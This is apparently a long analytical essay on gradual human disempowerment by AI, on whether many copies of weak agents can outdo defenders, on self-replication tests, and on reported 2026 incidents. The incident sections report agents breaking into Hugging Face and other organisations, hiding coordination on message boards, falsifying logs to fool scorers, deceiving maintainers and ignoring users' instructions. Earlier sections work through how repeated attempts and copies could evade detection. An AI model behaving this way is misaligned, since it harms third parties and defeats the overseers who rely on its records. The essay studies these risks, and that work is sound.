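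The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that it could lose much of its value if politicians relied on AI to suggest, draft and explain laws. Davidson thinks this could be an improvement if the AI were trustworthy, because people often make poor decisions. Kulveit asked whom such AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, elected politicians might end up simply approving its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship.

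Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that people need to work to have power. In many democracies they are among the most influential voters. But they live in societies that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire one day and so have a reason to protect pensions. Many pensioners also have homes and savings they built up while working. Their example therefore doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone had ever worked.

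Governments could try to secure people's income while people still have bargaining power. Davidson suggests giving everyone money from taxes on AI and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the government renewing its support every year. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that governments should pass a "token tax", a tax on the units in which AI models process text, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

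### Whether human work would become more valuable

Work that AI can't do may become more valuable as AI takes over the rest. If a hospital treatment takes five hours of paperwork and five hours of nursing, and AI does the paperwork almost free, the same budget pays for nearly twice as much nursing. Hospitals might then compete for nurses by offering better pay. But pay might not rise at all if thousands of former office workers retrained as nurses.

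Kulveit et al. and Drago and Laine both use simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the simulations where AI eventually automates every task, wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before AI takes over the last tasks. In a version where automation advances quickly but stops short of some tasks, wages fall sharply and later recover. Workers' prospects therefore depend heavily on whether AI remains unable to do some kinds of work. If AI does remain unable to do them, that is a strong objection to the idea that nearly everyone will lose their economic power.

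Drago and Laine reply that demand for human work is not enough if nobody will pay for it. Parents may prefer human teachers, for example, but a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to fund schools. Their argument depends on most people having already lost their income. As long as parents earn money and vote, they can pay for schools themselves or demand that the government fund them.

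### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out conflict. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. But people who saw their influence shrinking might organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI long before the worst happened, just as customers who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money.

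Davidson also thinks that a gradual process would give people time to understand the problem and use AI to help solve it. That is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but each step might look reasonable on its own. The imaginary ministry, for example, only had to decide whether to save $48 per claim, so it never had to decide whether to give up control.

Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance but think pressure from companies, governments and culture could overwhelm it. Jedlička is right that their account leaves out much of what usually happens when a technology threatens people's livelihoods. But his alternative is not entirely reassuring, because he thinks the conflict over AI could be one of AI's most disruptive effects.

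### The evidence on jobs and delegation

Drago and Laine predicted that companies would first hire fewer junior staff and only later dismiss experienced ones. The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, did not find widespread job losses, but it did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

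Remote work may also have contributed to the gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, can also be done from home, and companies may have become less willing to hire beginners because beginners are harder to train remotely. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare jobs that are equally suited to remote work but differ in how much of the work AI can do.

The Remote Labor Index tests directly whether AI can do paid work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which together represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with one that a paid professional produced. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's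 work is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in the first results published in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). By July 2026 the best score was 16.1 per cent (Import AI, 2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved it, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Part of the increase may come from better software around the models, which Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions alongside the new models.

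An agent that fails five projects out of six can't replace a freelancer, but it can still take some of the freelancer's work if clients try AI first. The score rose more than sixfold in about nine months and predates GPT-6 Astra. Even a very high score would be limited evidence that AI can do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, which whole jobs often are not.

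Surveys show that more companies are using AI, but they don't measure how much authority companies give it. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same US Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). That figure includes both firms that use a chatbot to draft emails and firms that let agents place orders.

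McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40 per cent of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. If competition were already forcing companies to delegate to AI as strongly as Kulveit and colleagues expect, more of them should be seeing a financial benefit. But companies may also delegate because they expect benefits later or fear falling behind.

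### How to measure lost power

The number of jobs lost to AI does not measure how much power people have lost. The imaginary ministry could keep all 1,000 caseworkers but have them approve the AI system's decisions without reading them, and the caseworkers would then no longer decide anything. A country could also automate millions of jobs while its people kept firm control of the government through elections, courts and a free press.

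Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including the share of major business decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If governments began to rely on AI companies for revenue as these two countries rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

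Sienicki and Sienicki propose rating people's influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They acknowledge that a single number doesn't show how influence is divided between people. A country where a few officials controlled everything could get the same score as one where everybody had a modest say.

Individual organisations could test their own control more easily. The ministry could run one office without the AI system for a week each year to see whether the staff still knew how to decide claims. It could also record how often caseworkers overrule the system. A low rate might mean that the system was usually right or that the caseworkers had stopped checking. To find out which, the ministry could secretly add 100 wrong decisions to the ones they review. Caseworkers who caught 90 of them would still have real control, but if they caught only 10, the system would in effect be deciding the claims.

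## Whether numbers, speed and copying make up for weaker ability

An AI system that usually fails can try again, and its operator can run thousands of copies at once. Such repetition can turn a small chance of success into a large one, although the labour-only case assumes that it makes no difference to human control. How much repetition helps depends on whether the copies fail for different reasons and on how people react when they notice a failure.

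### What repeated attempts can achieve

Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into a company's network on each attempt. If it makes 300 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, that failures have no consequences for the agent and that the company doesn't respond.

Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, because they had the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 90 per cent of companies have a defence that no copy can get past, and each attempt on any other company has a 10 per cent chance of success. The average chance is then 1 per cent per attempt. If attempts were independent, 300 of them on a single company would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Here the chance is only about 10 per cent, because in the other 90 per cent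 of cases every copy fails in the same way. The shared weakness protects companies less as a group, since 300 copies that each tried a different company would still have about a 95 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

Detection can matter even more. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who shuts down the whole effort. The agent's chance of succeeding before it is stopped is then at most 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 17 per cent, however many attempts it plans. If the defenders noticed only one attempt in 200, that limit would rise to about 67 per cent. If they could stop only the copy they had noticed, the other copies could continue.

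Long tasks are harder for an unreliable agent. If a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). If it can check each step and try it up to three times, each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and the whole task about 95 per cent. This assumes that the checks catch every error and that the agent can undo its mistakes. If the checks miss one error in five, the chance of completing the task falls to about 32 per cent.

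Weak agents gain most from repetition when they can easily tell whether they have succeeded. An agent trying to log in to a computer knows at once whether an attempt worked, but one trying to win over a government might wait months to find out, and a clumsy first attempt could ruin its chances on the second.

### How reliable agents are on long tasks

METR's time horizons show how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older model, had a shorter horizon at 50 per cent (2 hours 42 minutes) but a slightly longer one at 80 per cent (32 minutes). These estimates are rough, and METR's range of plausible values for Opus 4.5 at 50 per cent ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

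The 80 per cent figure matters more to an employer who can't check every result, and to an agent that gets only one chance. An agent that can retry unnoticed might manage with a success rate much lower than 50 per cent.

The gap between the two horizons also suggests that failures don't occur at random. A task of 4 hours 49 minutes is nearly eleven times as long as one of 27 minutes. If Opus 4.5 had an independent 80 per cent chance of completing each 27-minute stretch, it would complete the longer task only about 9 per cent of the time, but it succeeded 50 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that it found and corrected its own mistakes. Another is that some long tasks were well within its ability and others were beyond it.

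Whether copying helps depends on which of these explanations is correct. A second copy helps a great deal if the model completes each task in half its runs, but adds nothing if the model always completes the same half of the tasks.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that repetition more than made up for a model's weaker ability overall, but did not help with every task. An AI model tried to fix real faults in software, and automatic tests identified the attempts that worked. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43 per cent with a single attempt. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every fault, 250 of them would have fixed practically everything, but the model never fixed the other 44 per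 cent.

The automatic tests were essential. On mathematics problems without a reliable way to check answers, the model kept producing more correct solutions as it made more attempts, but the usual methods of selecting them stopped improving after several hundred.

### When a team of agents does better than one

Copies can also divide up a task and exchange information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team: members who worked separately, members directed by a coordinator, members who talked among themselves, and members who had a coordinator but also some direct discussion. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps.

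| Task | Best kind of team, compared with one agent | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, the average score rose from 35 per cent for one agent to 63 per cent for a team with a coordinator. The team's members could study different aspects of a company at the same time. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and make the object, while a team spent much of its effort on messages about who should do what.

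Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. In the office tasks, however, a single agent scored 63 per cent and the best team still did slightly better. The pattern gives some support to the idea that numbers help weak agents more than strong ones, although even weak agents need a task they can divide.

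In the study, teams of agents failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. The study also reports that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, but that figure is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of failed tasks.

Testing on a fixed budget is right for a company deciding how to spend its money, but less suitable for agents that have taken over other people's computers and can use more of them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a research team of Claude agents beat a single agent by 90 per cent on the company's own test, while using about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Much of that advantage may have come from the extra computing.

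Members of a team can also pass on what they learn. In an Anthropic experiment in October 2026, copies of a small model read notes left by earlier copies. After five generations, their success rate at setting themselves up on a new device had risen from 45 to 84 per cent, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The model hadn't changed, so testing one copy alone would have underestimated what a series of copies could do.

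### How many copies could run

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, estimated that the computing power a developer used to create the first human-level AI system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The number is so large because training a model takes far more computation than using it. For example, if training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year.

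In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a day's statistics for its chatbot, which allow a more up-to-date estimate. About 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, produced 168 billion tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so on average the chips served about 90,000 conversations at once, or 50 per chip.

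Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million H100s. At 50 copies per H100, they could run 750 million copies of a model like DeepSeek's. The number for agents would be much lower, because the 50-copy figure comes from short conversations and an agent on a long task has to keep far more text in memory. The largest models also need more computing power per copy. But a hundredth of 750 million would still be 7.5 million copies working day and night.

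Each of DeepSeek's copies wrote about 16 words per second, roughly six times as fast as people speak. Speed helps most when nothing else has to happen between attempts. If an attempt takes an hour, one agent needs 12.5 days to make 300 attempts, while 300 copies need one hour. Security staff who review records each morning might stop the single agent but would find the copies' work already finished. Speed is much less useful for a plan that depends on building a factory or waiting for an election.

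The chips also belong to companies and governments that use them for other things and would notice if millions of copies stopped doing their assigned work. Karnofsky assumed that the copies were as capable as people, so his estimate shows how large an AI population could be, but not whether weaker systems could do the same things.

### What spreads without intelligence

People have struggled to contain some things that had no intelligence at all. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another over the early internet. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected, though this figure began as little more than a guess. The US General Accounting Office put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

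Morris apparently didn't intend to do damage, but his program kept copying itself onto machines it had already reached, until they had no capacity for anything else. When he realised what was happening, a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the overloaded network delayed the message. Morris had lost control of a program that couldn't plan, learn or even detect attempts to stop it. Experts at several universities figured out how it worked within about a day, and most of the network recovered within a few more.

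The Mirai botnet of 2016 lasted longer than the Morris worm. A botnet is a network of devices that someone uses without their owners' knowledge, and Mirai consisted largely of home routers and internet-connected cameras. Its operators used it to attack Sony's PlayStation Network and also disrupted a company that directs internet traffic. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter became unavailable to many users in the United States and Europe. Mirai did more visible damage than the worm, but people directed it, so it was a case of misuse.

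Viruses have no intelligence, but those that infect people can cause great harm by copying themselves in large numbers. The virus behind COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters of genetic code, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic led to almost 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. The virus made so many copies of itself with small errors that a few happened to spread better, and natural selection made those more common. This let the virus get around some of the immunity that people had acquired.

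Invasive species show how hard it can be to reverse a release. In 1935 the Australian sugar industry brought in about 100 cane toads to eat beetles. The toads did little to control the beetles, and Australia now has an estimated 200 million toads. Cats, which LeCun says AI has yet to match in intelligence, have helped wipe out more than 20 of the country's native mammal species.

These examples show that something without human-level ability can spread, do great harm and become almost impossible to remove, but not that it could take over a society. That requires getting people to follow orders or making their cooperation unnecessary. None of the examples has ever governed anything, and although COVID-19 changed what governments did, they still made the decisions.

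Toads and viruses also find resources more easily than an AI system would. A toad can live on insects, and a virus can multiply in almost any human body. A language model needs electricity, an internet connection and a computer with enough memory, and the computer's owner may notice that it has slowed down. But an AI system could be as numerous as a virus and also have some ability to plan, which toads and viruses lack.

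### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has studied the skills an AI system would need to spread on its own. *RepliBench* (2025) divides these skills into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own files, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running. The researchers created 20 groups of tasks and tested five models.

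The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups when given the hardest versions. This is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of independent attempts would meet it. A system that has to do all of these things in turn would need to be much more reliable. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many parts of it and were improving quickly.

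In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. It still judged models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. They did better at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, than at keeping a copy running for a long time.

Later experiments joined the stages together. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several models to copy themselves to another computer on a test network, and some did. The researchers had put weaknesses in the network for the models to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's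 network for every new copy would be very easy to notice.

Small models avoid part of that problem. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether such models could spread across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models, starting with GLM-5.2, could complete the whole process in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their current rate.

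The experiment used a 30-billion-parameter model, which is well behind the best systems of 2026, so it is better evidence about weaker ability than an experiment with a leading model. But the test network was easy to attack because Anthropic had removed some security measures, and the experiment did not show that a model could spread through commercial data centres, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

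Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms and botnets since the early 2000s, told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear. He thinks they will mainly save attackers work, because the Mirai malware already ran on many kinds of device but a person had to adapt it to each new one. He also disputes the word "self-replicating", because a compromised device would not necessarily receive a complete copy of the model. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026).

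Whether such a system would spread depends on how quickly its copies are removed as well as on its skill. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. If each copy produces another every three days but survives for only two days on average, it leaves an average of two-thirds of a successor and the population dies out. If it survives for nine days, it leaves three successors, and the population grows until it runs out of suitable devices. Copies on company computers with security staff may be closer to the first case, but copies on televisions may survive longer because few people ever check whether their television has been hacked.

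### Amodei's warning about swarms

Interest in AI systems that spread grew after Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. Amodei wrote of his "worry" that an AI "swarm" might be able, in 6 to 12 months, to seize "the entire internet" through a lasting network of hijacked devices, with damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Many headlines were less guarded, reporting that AI could take over the internet within a year.

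"Such a swarm" refers to a group like the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable. In a longer extract in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Amodei argued that a swarm with greater abilities and a similar tendency to ignore what people wanted could have caused a catastrophe. He was describing what a future group of agents might be able to do, not predicting that one will do it.

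His stated reasons were the July attack and the accelerating progress of AI. The passage contains no calculation of how many devices a swarm could hijack, how long it could keep them or where it would get its computing power. Anthropic's experiments with household devices a month later provide some of this information, but only for a small test network. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), said that the likelihood of AI spreading on its own was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

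Several computer scientists doubt that anything could take over the whole internet. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out that the internet consists of many separate networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one type would leave the others working. John Thickstun of Cornell University says a swarm of AI systems would need enormous computing power, and the chips for it are scarce.

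These are good objections to the word "entire", but they are less reassuring about a smaller attack, which Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News could still be a disaster. The internet's variety also has limits. In 2024 a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). In the same article, Anthony Aguirre suggests that agents might rent computing power with money they had obtained. They could then use scarce chips if they paid enough, and the company renting them out might not know who its customer was.

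Amodei's claim is weak evidence on whether numbers make up for weaker ability, because he expected the swarm to be more capable than the one in July. If it succeeded, better hacking might be the main reason. A botnet that covered half the internet would also be a severe loss of control, but it would not be a government.

### Why numbers may favour people

A large group does not necessarily make good decisions. Suppose 101 agents vote on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. If each agent is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Adding weak reasoners makes a group more likely to choose whatever answer its members tend to favour, even if that answer is wrong.

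A million copies of an AI system won't help if a plan for taking power needs an idea that none of them can think of or recognise. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, partly because several strong young players analysed the position and recommended moves. It needed some members who could recognise a good move, but no copy in a group of identical copies is better than the rest.

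There are also more than eight billion people, including several million who work in computer security, and they have different skills and experience. They can cut cables, arrest accomplices and rebuild systems from backups. They also have long practice at working together through companies, courts and armies, while the agents in the study by Kim and colleagues often did worse together than alone.

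Defenders have AI too. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI to summarise the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. In this summary, LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any system trying to manipulate them, which would work like a spam filter. He also expects countermeasures to follow each new danger and advances to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would stay far ahead. If he is right, defenders could match any increase in attacking copies with an equal increase in their own. They would probably have more copies than attackers, since they own the data centres.

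This reply is strong for any single well-run organisation, where each extra attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. It is weaker for the world as a whole, because an attacker can look for the least protected target. If AI defenders fix a serious flaw in time at 95 per cent of organisations, the chance that at least one in a group of 100 is still exposed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. To cut that chance to 5 per cent, the defenders would have to succeed at about 99.95 per cent of organisations.

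Using several different AI systems for defence may help less than it seems to, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Attackers have this problem too, but they need only one attempt to work, while defenders need all their important defences to hold.

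### Testing how many weak agents equal a strong one

Researchers could measure directly how far greater numbers make up for weaker ability. They would build isolated copies of several organisations' networks, with realistic monitoring, human security staff and defensive AI. They would send in copies of a weak, a middling or a leading model, in groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and record how often each group gained control of the network and whether it still had control a month later.

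One strong agent might succeed in 60 per cent of trials. If the weak model's success rate rose from 2 per cent with one copy to 60 per cent with 1,000, numbers would have made up for its weaker ability, although it would have taken 1,000 copies to match one strong agent. If the rate levelled off at 15 per cent however many copies took part, numbers would not have done so. The researchers should repeat the test with a fixed total amount of computing power, with agents slowed to human speed, and with a mixture of models instead of identical copies, to separate the effects of computing power, speed and shared errors.

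The defenders should also be free to respond as they would in reality, by shutting down machines, changing passwords and warning other organisations. Without that freedom, the experiment would mostly repeat the simple calculation for 300 attempts with a 1 per cent chance of success each. Even a good experiment of this kind would cover only attacks on computers. To find out whether a thousand mediocre negotiators can do the work of one excellent one, researchers would need to have them negotiate with people who remember earlier bad offers.

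## Whether the incidents of 2026 count as loss of control

The labour-only case assumes that the people who run AI systems contain them competently. In 2026, several organisations that should have been good at containing them failed to do so. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems during tests, and an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute tried to trick real people into running malicious code. Some experts call such events loss of control, while others consider them ordinary engineering failures.

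### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, cut off from the internet. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use.

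Some of the 898 tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they began leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI service, and some used the same service to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

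Three researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others.

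According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some internal data and four private collections of code. Most of the agents used an unreleased research model. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out.

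| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | One OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how much it mattered |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to a test in which agents were exchanging messages, but advised that the test could continue |
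| 4–5 July | Overloaded the internal service until it failed | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network and took over a research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |

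The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why so many ended then. A week later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details that OpenAI's agents had been using. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its own agents were the attackers when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the login details.

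The independent investigation covered only the period OpenAI chose, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI could remove confidential details. The researchers also had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read most of the records. The later attack on OpenAI's own network was outside the investigation's scope. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, little is public about that attack except how broad it was and that it involved a model from the Astra family.

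### What the agents were trying to achieve

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. The attack had first looked like an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within about four hours of setting up the message board. Some had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

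Many agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. More than 7 per cent of the records the researchers examined contained a false entry, though the false entries they saw were small trials and easy to spot. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since their target was the automatic scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done.

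Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published extracts from the agents' written reasoning that show some of this caution. One agent noted that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data.

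### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during security tests. Hindustan Times briefly describes each. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed, and got into an outside system, where it read a user's personal information. Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

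The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to persuade one of the project's real maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages, some of which carried harmful files. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that it had never seen a model target real people in this way.

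Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. These totals don't show that Mythos 5 is more likely to misbehave, because that depends on how many runs each model had, and one run can contain several actions. But the case is harder to explain as a mix-up than Opus 4.7's attack on the wrong business, because when people objected, the agent tried to mislead them.

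### Later disclosures

More cases at OpenAI became public in the autumn. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the company's agents took over an old German wiki in the spring and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks after learning of it. The agents also posed as the site's administrator. In September the company disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) highlights one that involved removing an "obligation to be subservient".

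On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges at least 80 incidents, including access to government databases that hold sensitive health information. No court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that California had singled it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The attorney general's office says that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations that its agents got into their systems, and that most of these cases had not been public before, Inc. Russia reports.

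Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed a milder case. An agent whose working context had been reset wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the cause was safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Other cases in November came from everyday use. Meta's agent, Muse, read employees' private messages on the app Signal, which Meta called an isolated incident. The security company NewCore found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. One employee told the bot four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried to get into every app it had ever been connected to. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*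 reports that the bot obtained no employee data.

### What the incident counts can tell us

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, tracks reported loss-of-control incidents. It counted about 340 in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. At the August rate, it would count 80 incidents, the number California attributes to OpenAI, in a week. This suggests that the two counts cover very different kinds of event.

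Because the centre counts reports, its figure depends on how many people use agents, how often they notice something wrong and whether they tell anyone. If the number of users doubled and the agents behaved no worse than before, the number of reports would probably double too. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack a week into the 30-day period, and people who had read about it may have been quicker to report odd behaviour by their own agents. The rise from March to August was only about 8 per cent, so either an increase in users or the publicity could easily account for it.

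Incidents can also be undercounted, because a company may keep one secret, as OpenAI did with the German wiki, or may never find out about it. A count also doesn't distinguish between an agent that opens the wrong calendar and hundreds of agents that break into a company. To learn whether agents are becoming harder to control, researchers would need the number of serious incidents per million hours of agent use, so companies would have to publish both their serious incidents and their hours of use.

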